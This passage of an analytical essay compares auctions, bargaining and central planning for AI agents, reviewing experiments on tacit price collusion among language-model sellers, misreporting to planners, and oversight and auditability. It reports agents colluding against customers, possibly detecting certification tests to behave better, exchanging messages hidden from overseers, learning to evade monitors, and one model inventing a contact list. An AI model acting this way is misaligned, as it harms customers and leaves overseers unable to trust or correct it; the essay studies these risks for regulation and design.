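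A planner could avoid the problem by assigning each job to a server. Posting prices might not solve it, because if all nine jobs are worth the same, identical agents may all choose the same server whatever the two prices are. Even if the prices left them indifferent between the servers, someone would still have to decide which jobs go where. An auctioneer that can limit sales and break ties would solve this.

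The experiment also tested whether agents would discover what an outdated report had missed. In one stage, a server had recovered but no agent had used it yet. When the instructions didn't explain that the server could recover, no agent tried it in 1,152 decisions. With that explanation and a more detailed status report, 99% of the Haiku agents and 58% of the Luna agents tried it. Hayek's person on the spot would be useful here, but an AI agent may need to know that the situation can change before it checks.

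### Who should know what

Sharing more information can also change how agents bargain. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in auctions and negotiations while varying what agents knew about one another. In one version agents saw only rankings, such as which buyer valued the item most, and in another they saw everyone's exact values and costs.

In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named one price for a single item. A program matched the highest offers with the lowest asking prices, and a pair traded if the buyer's offer was at least the seller's price. The table shows the share of possible gains that each group achieved.

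| Model | Only rankings known | Exact values known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |

The program still paired buyers and sellers who could have gained from trading. But sellers who knew the buyers' values asked for more, and buyers who knew the sellers' costs offered less, so many pairs failed to agree on a price. In the case for prices, A already had a selfish reason to keep the figure 9 private, and these auctions suggest that secrecy can also help the group.

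Exact values had mixed effects when two agents negotiated over two goods. GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten goods, which allowed many more possible exchanges, exact values helped nine of the ten models. Agents seem to need more detail when good trades are hard to find.

Exact information could also strengthen the advantage of moving first. In negotiations over a single item with only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 97.3% of the gain when they knew the buyer's value, and 68.8% when they knew only that a worthwhile deal existed.

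Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that looked for the exchange with the greatest total gain, which both agents could then accept or refuse. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum. Agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with only rankings, because exact values led them to demand more. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values, and a real one would have to get them from the agents.

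### A simulated planner that beats a market

The experiments with AI agents involve small groups. Fernández Salguero's June 2026 simulation covers whole artificial economies, but its firms follow fixed formulas. The planner won in all 15 test economies and under each of 25 ways of weighting the different kinds of failure. Its average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the basic market. A search for conditions in which the planner would lose to an improved market found none. The closest case was a capacity shortage, where the planner's loss was 0.24 and the improved market's was 0.32.

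Fernández Salguero treats such one-sided results as a reason to check whether the test was hard enough. Besides the planner's better information about which industries supply which, several features of the simulation helped it win:

- A sector that starts without a firm never gets one, so high prices cannot attract new suppliers there as they would in a real market.
- The planner has a rule to meet at least 94% of the demand for essential goods when capacity allows, and unmet demand for essentials is one of the failures that count most in the score.
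- The planner's score for violating people's rights is always zero, whatever it does.
- The score treats everything the planner produces as available to consumers, although other industries need some of it as inputs.

The simulation also tests honest reporting, and the planner passes. The test compares a case in which everyone tells the truth with one in which everyone exaggerates by between 15% and 140%, and it penalises reports that differ too much from an independent estimate of each participant's needs. It doesn't check whether one participant could gain by lying while the others stay honest, which a strategy-proof rule has to prevent. It also assumes that the planner already has a reasonable estimate of the truth.

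The planner's victory therefore shows how its rules perform in an economy built largely to suit them. A fairer test would give both sides the same technology and let firms enter new sectors. It would also let the simulation determine the planner's failures instead of setting some of them in advance.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares prices, bargaining and planning in one setting where agents have private information and rival principals. *Worse Together* has separate users but no prices and no dishonest reports. The matching study has no private information. Erdogan and colleagues tested auctions and bargaining in different markets, so their scores don't show which works better. Project Deal and Magentic Marketplace had no central planner, and the agents in Economy of Minds all worked for one owner.

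The shared computing budget in *Worse Together* would be a good starting point for comparing these arrangements. Researchers could tell each agent privately what its principal's jobs are worth and reward it only for its own principal's gain. The same agents would divide the same budget in four ways: by auction, by negotiation from equal starting shares, through a coordinator that gives tokens away, and through a coordinator that charges each agent for the loss it causes the others.

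The instructions would have to be equally good under every arrangement, since the team lead's advantage may have come partly from better instructions. The researchers would also need to count the tokens that agents use for bidding, negotiating and reporting, because a negotiation that finds the best split but uses a tenth of the budget is not fully efficient.

The original ten-hour example would be a poor test, because even an equal split achieves 70 out of a possible 74. A better test would make C's job worthless with less than four hours. An equal split then gives C three hours and twenty minutes that it cannot use, and the total falls to about 53 out of a possible 70. The experiment should include many jobs like this.

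Researchers should run each coordinator twice, first with scripted honest reports and then with agents free to report what they like. If the coordinator that gives tokens away does much worse the second time and the one that charges does not, the advantage of giving tokens away depended on honest reports. If neither does worse, the agents are reporting honestly even when lying would benefit them, and a planner may not need to charge. This second outcome seems unlikely, because agents in the matching study often misreported when the rules rewarded it.

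Such an experiment would be expensive, because a single run of one team of Opus 5 agents through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* takes about 3.4 billion tokens, and a useful comparison would need many runs of each arrangement. A smaller version with four users and a few dozen jobs could show whether the coordinator still performs best once its users have a reason to lie.

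## How each arrangement affects collusion

Agents with rival principals can also cooperate at somebody else's expense. Suppose B asks for two hours instead of four in the auction for the ten hours. A and C will each take four at any price between 3 and 5, so exactly ten hours now sell at any price in that range. If the seller chooses the lowest price, the results change as follows.

| | B asks for four hours | B asks for two hours | Change |
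|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| A's gain | 16 | 24 | +8 |
| B's gain | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C's gain | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| Seller's revenue | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Total value | 74 | 70 | −4 |

B only breaks even by holding back, so it has no reason to do so on its own. But A gains 8 and can pay B to do it. This is *explicit collusion*, in which rivals agree on what to bid or charge. Of the 20 the seller loses, 16 goes to A and C. The other 4 is wasted because two hours go to C instead of B's urgent work, and each hour is worth 2 less to C.

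In *tacit collusion*, rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message between them. Buyers can also keep prices below that level in the same way. Suppose the auction runs every night and A and B take turns holding back. On the nights A holds back, A gains 12 instead of 16, while B gains 16 instead of 8. Over two nights A is 4 better off and B is 8 better off, so each has a reason to keep taking turns as long as the other does.

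### Prices: sellers that avoid price wars

In most experiments on AI agents and collusion, the agents are sellers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, but it did not know how demand worked and could not send messages. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion.

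In this market a unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone, is about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93. The agents quickly began charging more than the competitive price under both prompts that Fish and colleagues tried. Agents told not to undermine profitability earned close to monopoly profits, while those reminded that a lower price usually sells more set lower prices.

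The agents charged high prices partly to avoid price wars. When Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in some runs and replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding price wars, the agent charged substantially more. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price with low prices of their own for several rounds. The main result held when the researchers switched to GPT-5.2, and they found a similar result in auctions where the winner pays its own bid.

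Figures from a four-seller version of this market, in Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*, show why a selfish seller might avoid undercutting. At the monopoly price, each seller earns 0.20 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34, but if the others then compete for good, it earns 0.08 in every later round. The cut brings in 0.14 once and then costs 0.12 a round. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. Keeping the price high pays if

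δ ≥ 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.12ρ),

where ρ is the chance that rivals notice the cut. If they always notice, δ must be at least 0.54. If they notice half the time, it must be at least 0.70. Collusion therefore needs patient sellers who can see one another's prices.

### Differences between the sellers

The formula comes from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, in which Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether collusion survives when sellers differ. They told some agents to care about future profits and others to care only about the current round, and hid the rival's past prices from some agents. The table shows how far average prices ended up above the competitive level.

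| Two sellers | DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both see past prices | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% | 36% |
| Both patient, one cannot see the rival's past prices | 7% | 42% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile. That fits the DeepSeek results, but mismatched pairs of GPT-5-mini, the more capable model, still charged more than matched DeepSeek pairs. A monopolist would maximize profit by charging only about 31% above the competitive price, and the GPT-5-mini pairs charged even more than that.

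Other differences between sellers had mixed effects. When a language model faced a seller using Q-learning, an older method that learns by trial and error, prices never settled and ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. But pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one left prices 21% above that level, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one.

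Adding sellers weakened collusion, but much less than Keppo and colleagues report. They give prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measured all three against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price should fall as more sellers compete. Lee gives 1.33 for four sellers, which would make the excess about 23%. The same calculation for five gives a competitive price of about 1.31 and an excess of about 15%.

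#### Models from different companies

Lee tested whether having sellers buy their models from different companies reduces collusion. In each market, four sellers competed for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee ran 20 markets for each of 11 combinations of models. In the table, an index of 0 means sellers earned the competitive profit, and 1 means they earned the monopoly profit. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

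| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and unmixed ones 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than any other model's average, and adding it tended to keep prices up. The market with one of each model looks much more competitive, but none of the seven differences between mixed markets and their unmixed counterparts remains significant after Lee corrects for multiple comparisons.

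The seller that raised the price often profited least. In mixed markets, DeepSeek usually charged slightly less than Claude or Gemini and earned more. A court that assumed the firm leading a price increase gained the most from it could therefore blame the wrong firm.

High prices don't always mean that sellers are colluding. The GPT sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly price, where they earned less than they would have by competing, and their notes almost never mentioned cooperation. Hadfield and Koh raise a similar question about older learning algorithms, which may keep prices high because they rarely try low ones. If so, making them experiment more could bring prices down. Customers pay too much either way, but punishing sellers for collusion may achieve little if they aren't colluding.

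#### How a firm sets up its agent

The same model can compete or keep prices high depending on the information it gets and how often it revises its pricing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market with identical products, where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Agents that set a price each round using a full list of past prices, including their rival's, could keep prices high. Agents that used summaries and revised their pricing every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other.

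Most of the standard learning algorithms in this market also ended up competing, but some needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to do so. Language models can reach high prices within a few dozen rounds. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They warn that checking an agent's model and prompt is not enough to predict its prices.

### Warnings, penalties and new sellers

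Telling agents not to collude is the easiest remedy to apply, but its effect depends heavily on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three remedies in seven runs each. The index here compares prices instead of profits, and the results are for the prompt that had led to higher prices.

| Remedy | Collusion index |
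|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 |
| Penalty that grows with past overcharging | 0.08 |
| Extra seller that sets random prices | −0.37 |

Keppo and colleagues got a much larger effect from instructions. When they told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, patient pairs cut their prices to 29% below the competitive level, almost down to cost. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a small DeepSeek model given such an instruction instead raised its average price from 1.67 to 1.90. Its profits fell only because the higher price drove customers away, so the seller and its customers were both worse off. GPT-5.4 responded better to the same kind of instruction.

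Firms also have little reason to give an instruction that lowers their profits, and outsiders can't easily check whether they have. That makes penalties more attractive. Under Garra's rule, each seller's penalty is an estimated chance of detection, based on how high prices are, multiplied by the seller's accumulated overcharges. The agents were not told the rule and saw only their profits after the penalty was subtracted. By the final 50 rounds the penalty took less than 5% of profit on average, yet prices stayed close to the competitive level.

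In the certification paper's experiments, fines of a similar size from an AI "warden" barely reduced collusion. The warden was a language model that set each fine using its own judgment, so its fines may have tracked high prices less reliably than Garra's formula did. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested remedies for collusion in markets where firms choose how much to produce. According to Lee's summary, outside enforcement reduced collusion, but a ban written into the prompt did not.

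Using a formula like Garra's requires knowing the competitive price. Anyone can calculate it in the simulation, but a real regulator would have to estimate each firm's costs and how customers respond to prices. PJM can do something similar for power plants because it can measure the fuel they use. For most products, a regulator that estimated the competitive price too low would punish firms for charging enough to cover their costs.

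The extra seller had the largest effect in Garra's test, even though it chose its prices at random around the old competitive level. Some of that effect came from ordinary competition, since a third seller takes customers from the other two. The extra seller also pushed prices below the new competitive level, which could eventually drive firms out of the market.

### Bargaining: easier agreements, better evidence

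In most of these pricing experiments, the sellers could not talk to one another. Tacit collusion is hard mainly because sellers must settle on one of many possible high prices without discussing it, and open-ended messages remove that difficulty. In a message, unlike in an auction bid, A can offer to pay B 4 for holding back tonight, explain why both will gain, and propose what happens if either cheats.

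The messages also leave evidence. If two firms' chatbots emailed each other about raising prices, prosecutors could use the emails under existing law, according to the certification paper. Records can also break up a cartel from the inside, because many authorities let off the first member to confess. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe how the truck maker MAN revealed a European price-fixing cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The other members had to pay €2.93 billion between them.

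An operator that keeps its agent's messages could hand over a full account of any collusion, so every member of a cartel of agents would have to worry that another might confess first. The records would be weaker evidence if the agents concealed their collusion, and Idowu and colleagues cite research in which language models exchanged hidden messages that an overseer could not detect.

Private negotiation also makes it harder for colluders to monitor one another, because sellers who agree separate terms with each customer can't see what the others charge. This lowers ρ in the formula above, so sellers must be more patient to keep prices high. Bargaining therefore seems to make collusion easier to start, but it may also make it easier to cheat.

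### Planning: joint lies and captured planners

If a planner hands out the hours without a price, the agents have no price to fix, but they can still coordinate what they tell the planner. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charges deter an agent from lying alone, but not a group from agreeing to hide the value of its less urgent work.

Joint exaggeration can do even more damage. Suppose the shared dataset, which is worth 6 to A, 5 to B and 4 to C, would now cost 20 to build. Its total value is only 15, so it isn't worth building. The rule charges each agent the cost minus what the others reported, or nothing if the others' reports already cover the cost. If A alone exaggerates and claims a value of 20, the planner builds the dataset and charges A 11 for something worth 6 to it. If A and B both claim 20, the others' reports cover the cost for every agent, so all three pay nothing and the planner spends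 20 on something worth 15.

Agents may be able to collude without exchanging messages. Copies of one model can respond alike to the same situation, as they did when choosing between two servers. If every copy exaggerated its report by half, a planner that checked the reports against one another would not detect it.

Rival buyers can also use a shared coordinator to collude against a seller. Suppose A, B and C all buy through one coordinator. It can have them ask for four, four and two hours whatever the price, so competition between them no longer pushes the price up. The hours still go to their best uses, for the full value of 74, but the seller may receive almost nothing. This collusion avoids the usual waste, at least until the seller stops offering hours.

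Capturing the planner takes less effort than organising a cartel, because colluders have only one party to win over. Suppose C's principal persuades the coordinator's operator to count C's needs at one and a half times their reported value. C's urgent work then ranks at 7.5 an hour, above B's 7. The total falls to 70, as it did when C exaggerated, even though every agent reported honestly.

Idowu and colleagues describe a subtler kind of capture among human regulators, who can come to share an industry's views after years of working with it. Agencies rotate staff to prevent this. The operator of an AI coordinator could similarly replace the model from time to time, though the new model would lack some of what the old one had learned about its users. Replacing the model would not help if the bias came from rules the operator had written.

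### What prevention costs

Sealed bids make collusion harder because a member of a cartel can break the agreement on price before the others notice. In an open auction, rivals can signal their intentions through their bids and punish a cheat at once. But if bidders in a sealed auction pay what they bid, they have to guess how low they can bid and still win. Suppose B bids 4.50 for each urgent hour, hoping for a bargain, while C bids 4.80. C gets four hours and B two, and the total is 70 instead of 74. Keeping current bids secret also doesn't always stop collusion when the same bidders meet repeatedly, as shown by the agents in Fish and colleagues' auctions, where winners also paid their own bids.

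Hiding past prices goes further. The European Commission did something like this in container shipping when, according to Idowu and colleagues, it made companies stop announcing future price rises that they were not committed to making. Limits on information also reduce efficiency, because honest traders use past prices to plan. A ban on messages would prevent useful deals, such as A paying C to give up the two hours that slowed A's work.

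Keppo and colleagues suggest encouraging firms to use different kinds of algorithm. In Lee's results, adding Gemini to a market tended to raise prices, so this looks unreliable as a general rule. Variety can also be expensive if it forces some firms to use a weaker model, as the prices in Project Deal showed.

Monitoring the whole market lets agents bid and negotiate freely. Electricity regulators already monitor markets this way, looking for signs of collusion such as several plants withdrawing capacity together. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that audits of one agent at a time can miss coordination that is visible only across agents. They propose that regulators count a market's independent decision-makers. In one online auction they studied, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators.

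The main drawback of monitoring is false alarms. Rivals that all raise prices when fuel costs rise can look like a cartel, and so can agents that share a delivery van to save money. Idowu and colleagues warn that heavy penalties may make agents avoid useful cooperation. A monitor also needs to see every trader's bids, which traders may not want to share.

### The law in 2026

Most competition law would treat A's payment to B as illegal, but not their silent turn-taking. Lawmakers have tolerated tacit collusion partly because they thought people would rarely manage to collude without talking. The pricing experiments give reason to doubt that the same is true of software.

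California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms", which are tools that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such a tool as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or pressuring others to adopt the prices such a tool recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to begin with facts that rule out independent decisions.

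The plaintiff would still eventually have to prove a conspiracy or pressure. If A and B each used their own agent and never agreed on anything, their turn-taking would probably remain legal in California, even if both agents ran on the same model.

US federal authorities have focused on shared data. The Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targets the use of competitors' private information. A coordinator planning for several rival firms would hold the same kind of information and could attract the same attention. Fish and colleagues also quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a department official, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

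### Should agents need a certificate?

The certification paper argues that requiring evidence of an agreement, as the law does, will not work for AI agents. Its experiments used steering, the addition of a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. Depending on the pattern's strength, the same small DeepSeek model either competed almost perfectly or colluded heavily. Seven models, including the DeepSeek model itself, judged its written reasoning, and none could reliably tell whether it was competing or colluding. If neither a firm's instructions nor its agent's reasoning reveals collusion, regulators have to judge agents by their behaviour.

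The paper therefore proposes that agents pass a test before they make market decisions. The test's tasks would stay off the public internet and change often. Examiners would measure prices and profits. To pass, an agent would have to charge close to the competitive price, and earning no extra profit would not be enough. It would face copies of itself as well as known colluders and competitors. The certificate for passing would apply to one prompt template, and fine-tuning the model or adding instructions would void it.

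An agent might recognise the test and behave better than it would in actual use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. The paper raises this problem and suggests checking the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected the test.

Certification is also difficult because collusion depends on which models sell together. In Lee's markets, four DeepSeek sellers scored only 0.24, but two DeepSeek and two Gemini sellers together scored 0.73. With ten certified models and four sellers per market, examiners would have 715 possible combinations to test. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that examiners would also have to fix how often an agent acts and which past prices it sees. Testing could still identify models that collude in almost any setting, but a certificate couldn't guarantee competitive prices.

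Critics also say that certification would hold software to a stricter standard than people, who may legally follow a rival's prices. The paper replies that the law tolerates this in people because it is difficult and unstable, and that AI agents remove the difficulty. Which side is right depends mainly on whether AI agents do so outside the laboratory.

### From the laboratory to real markets

Sceptics point out that the experiments use a handful of sellers, unchanging costs and a simple formula for demand, while real sellers face new competitors, sudden changes and customers who remember being overcharged. The certification paper argues that real markets also have features that help collusion, such as regular seasons and the same rivals year after year. Both points are reasonable. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high despite random noise and differences in demand, but a simulation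 with a few added complications can't show how often collusion happens in real markets.

Evidence from real markets gives some reason to worry about collusion. German petrol stations gained access to pricing algorithms in 2017. Lee describes a later study by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Fish and colleagues cite another study in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. But the petrol software predates today's language models, and firms that expect to raise their prices may be more likely to buy such tools.

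A better test would follow many local markets as sellers hand their pricing to language models. Researchers would need each seller's prices, its costs, the date it adopted an agent and the model the agent runs on. They could compare markets where no seller, one seller or every seller had an agent. If margins rose only where every seller had one, tacit collusion would be a likely cause. If margins rose just as much for sellers with no local rivals, the rise would instead mean that agents are better at judging what customers will pay.

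Model updates could provide a stronger test, because AI companies usually schedule them for reasons unrelated to local demand. If margins jumped or fell soon after an update, but only in markets where every seller used an agent, changes in demand would be unlikely to explain it.

Researchers could also pay some sellers to cut their prices in randomly chosen weeks. If rivals' agents lowered their prices for several weeks and then returned to the old level, they would be behaving like the agents in the laboratory. If they instead kept prices low for as long as it won them customers, and margins hardly changed when every seller had an agent, the laboratory results would be a poor guide to real markets.

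## What people can oversee and audit under each arrangement

Suppose B's job failed to run last night and its principal wants to know why. It helps if somebody was watching while the agents divided the ten hours, and if an outsider can work out afterwards who decided what and on what grounds, which is what auditability means here. Somebody may also have had the power to stop or change the allocation in time. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee having the others. A complete log is little use for recovering money that an agent has already spent, and a person with the power to stop an allocation may not know when to use it. Principals can't be relied on to raise the alarm either, since people in Project Deal mostly didn't notice when a weaker agent got them worse deals.

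### Prices leave short records

The auction for the ten hours produced a record of only twelve numbers. Anyone who has them can quickly check whether the seller raised the price when demand exceeded ten hours, lowered it when hours would have gone unsold, and charged everyone the same price, 5. A program can run this check on a million auctions because every record has the same format. A supervisor can also follow the price and the total sold during trading.

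An auditor can learn little from the numbers about why an agent bid as it did. Suppose B asked for only two hours at a price of 3. It may have had little work to do, misunderstood its principal, or taken A's money to hold back. The bid would look the same in all three cases, so audits for collusion need other evidence.

Whoever runs an auction can pause it or add a surcharge without knowing why anyone is bidding, but may have to act very quickly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which automated trading contributed to, US shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, cites the crash and describes how shopping agents could cause something similar. One insurer cuts its price slightly and thousands of agents switch to it. The insurer responds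 by raising its price, so they all move to the next-cheapest insurer, which does the same. A pause would break the cycle, but it would also delay customers with good reasons to switch.

### Bargaining leaves long records

Negotiation messages can record reasons that a bid leaves out. When A offers C 11 for two hours, it may explain that C's job is slowing its own work. But there may be too many messages to read. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million during the Navier–Stokes work. Those agents weren't bargaining, but rival agents could easily write as many. At ten seconds a message, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than three and a half years to read them all.

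Reid and colleagues describe how overloaded reviewers start approving requests by reflex, trust automated output too much and eventually lose the skill to judge it. They suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when that load is exceeded. Software can search and summarise the agents' messages, but it may make the same mistakes as the agents. In a study of over 350 language models that Reid and colleagues cite, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

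Agents also use their messages to bargain. If A tells C that it can't pay more than 6 an hour, an auditor who reads only their messages won't learn that it could pay 9. A's written reasoning is better evidence, but a model's stated reasons don't always match what drives its actions. Reid and colleagues still count such reasoning among the best tools for monitoring agents. They warn that training for performance can make the reasoning harder to read, and that training agents against a monitor can teach them to evade it.

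Records can mislead even when no agent is trying to deceive anyone. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for it for four days while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

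A stricter message format would make negotiations easier to check. Two common standards provide part of such a format. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents find one another, delegate tasks and negotiate. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that both standardise how messages travel but don't ensure that the resulting deal is efficient or honest. They built a layer that checks each message against the negotiation's rules before the other side receives it, and outcomes varied less with both models they tested. Such a layer could reject an acceptance of an offer that nobody made, but it would have more trouble with unusual conditions attached to an offer, which are a large part of what makes bargaining useful.

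Each principal can stop its own agent, but undoing a finished deal takes the other side's cooperation. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The agent could have avoided this by checking its authority again just before committing.

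### Planning leaves one decision to inspect

A planner's file can contain everything its decision depended on: the objective, the agents' reports, the limits and the plan. For the ten hours, an auditor could run the linear programme again and confirm the total of 74. If the operator had secretly inflated C's needs, the auditor would find that the plan was worth only 70 at the reported values. Rerunning the programme would not show whether the agents' reports were honest.

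It also requires an explicit objective. The coordinator that outperformed teams in *Worse Together* was a language model with a general instruction to do its best for everyone. An auditor who ran it again might get a different plan and have no way to tell whether either was biased. An organisation that wants flexibility and auditability could have a language model turn users' requests into numbers and an ordinary program use them to choose the plan. Auditors would still need to check the numbers, but they could do that one request at a time.

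A plan is easy to change because one new number in the objective can alter everybody's allocation, but a mistake in that number can affect everybody too. If A's agent crashes before the auction, B and C can still use all ten hours, for a total of 52. If the coordinator crashes, nobody gets any hours unless there is a backup. An auction with a single auctioneer has the same weakness, so only direct bargaining avoids it entirely.

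Stopping a planner may also leave the agents it launched running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues warn of this problem with coordinators, and recommend passing the shutdown signal on to every agent the coordinator started and giving each agent a time limit.

### When nobody checks the whole result

Putting one agent in charge does not ensure that any agent takes responsibility for the final result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided a programming job among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and had the same goals, so rival interests can't explain what went wrong.

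One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The researchers asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. They tested it on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The budget covers treatment for only 14, so the agents had to decide which goal to miss.

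With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with the other two models. On a second job, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from a team's results on a different job.

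Srinivasan and colleagues looked for *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it endangered patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did each of these less often than single agents. The table shows each arrangement's gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, and how much of that gain remains after the researchers account for these three behaviours.

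| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears in the last column, which suggests that most of it came from checking the whole program and acting on the results. But the researchers didn't control these behaviours directly, so the table is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be. On the news job, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

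The safety lead was one of the eight coders, which the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having coders refer concerns to the manager or review one another's work. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the job. On its own, it helped modestly and inconsistently. It barely changed how often agents tested the program or noticed danger, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy, though it still left Opus 4.6's teams 8 points behind on the news job.

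An independent ethics lead also improved consulting proposals by teams of Opus 4.1 agents, including proposals that responded to dubious requests such as getting around sanctions. This remedy is harder to apply to A, B and C, because no principal can appoint a lead over its rivals' agents, and A's principal would be unlikely to let C's agent edit its files. An auction house or a coordinator could assign one agent to watch the overall result and give that agent the power to halt it. Agents that bargain directly would first have to agree on which agent should have that role.

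### How far a failure can spread

Tomašev and colleagues use the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether people designed them or they arose unplanned as agents spread, and by *permeability*, which is how easily events in the sandbox affect the human economy and vice versa.

A company that gives its teams' agents tokens they can spend only on computing time has designed an economy with low permeability. If the token price collapses, some jobs run late, but nobody loses savings. Shopping agents that spend their users' money across the web form an unplanned and highly permeable economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect this second kind to emerge by default. Permeability depends on the choices of many firms and users, so no firm can reduce it alone.

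A completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because agents' work eventually has to reach people. The proposed controls therefore apply where the agent economy meets the human one. Agents could trade in their own currency, with rules and some human oversight for exchanging it into ordinary money. If a fault made agents bid a thousand times the usual price, supervisors could suspend currency exchange before the losses reached anyone's bank account. Regulators could also require agents to pass tests in a sealed environment before working in high-risk sectors. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend supervised pilots with a narrow purpose, such as managing a university campus's energy use.

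A separate currency for AI agents contains financial losses much better than other kinds of harm. If a hospital relies on agents to schedule operations, a halt in the agents' market delays patients even if no money passes between the agents' economy and the ordinary one. A halt in a central planner that uses no money would delay them too. Firms could also avoid the currency by selling the same computing time for dollars elsewhere, unless the law stopped them.

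### Tools for holding agents to account

#### Identity and credentials

B's principal can't complain about another agent without knowing whose agent it was. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent a lasting identifier linked to an accountable person or organisation. The need is already clear on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

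A *verifiable credential* adds evidence about an agent's record. For example, a marketplace could sign a statement that a seller has completed 500 sales. The seller can then show it to a new buyer, who can check the signature but still has to decide whether to trust the marketplace. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a claim without revealing the facts behind it. A could use one to prove that it can afford a deal without disclosing its budget.

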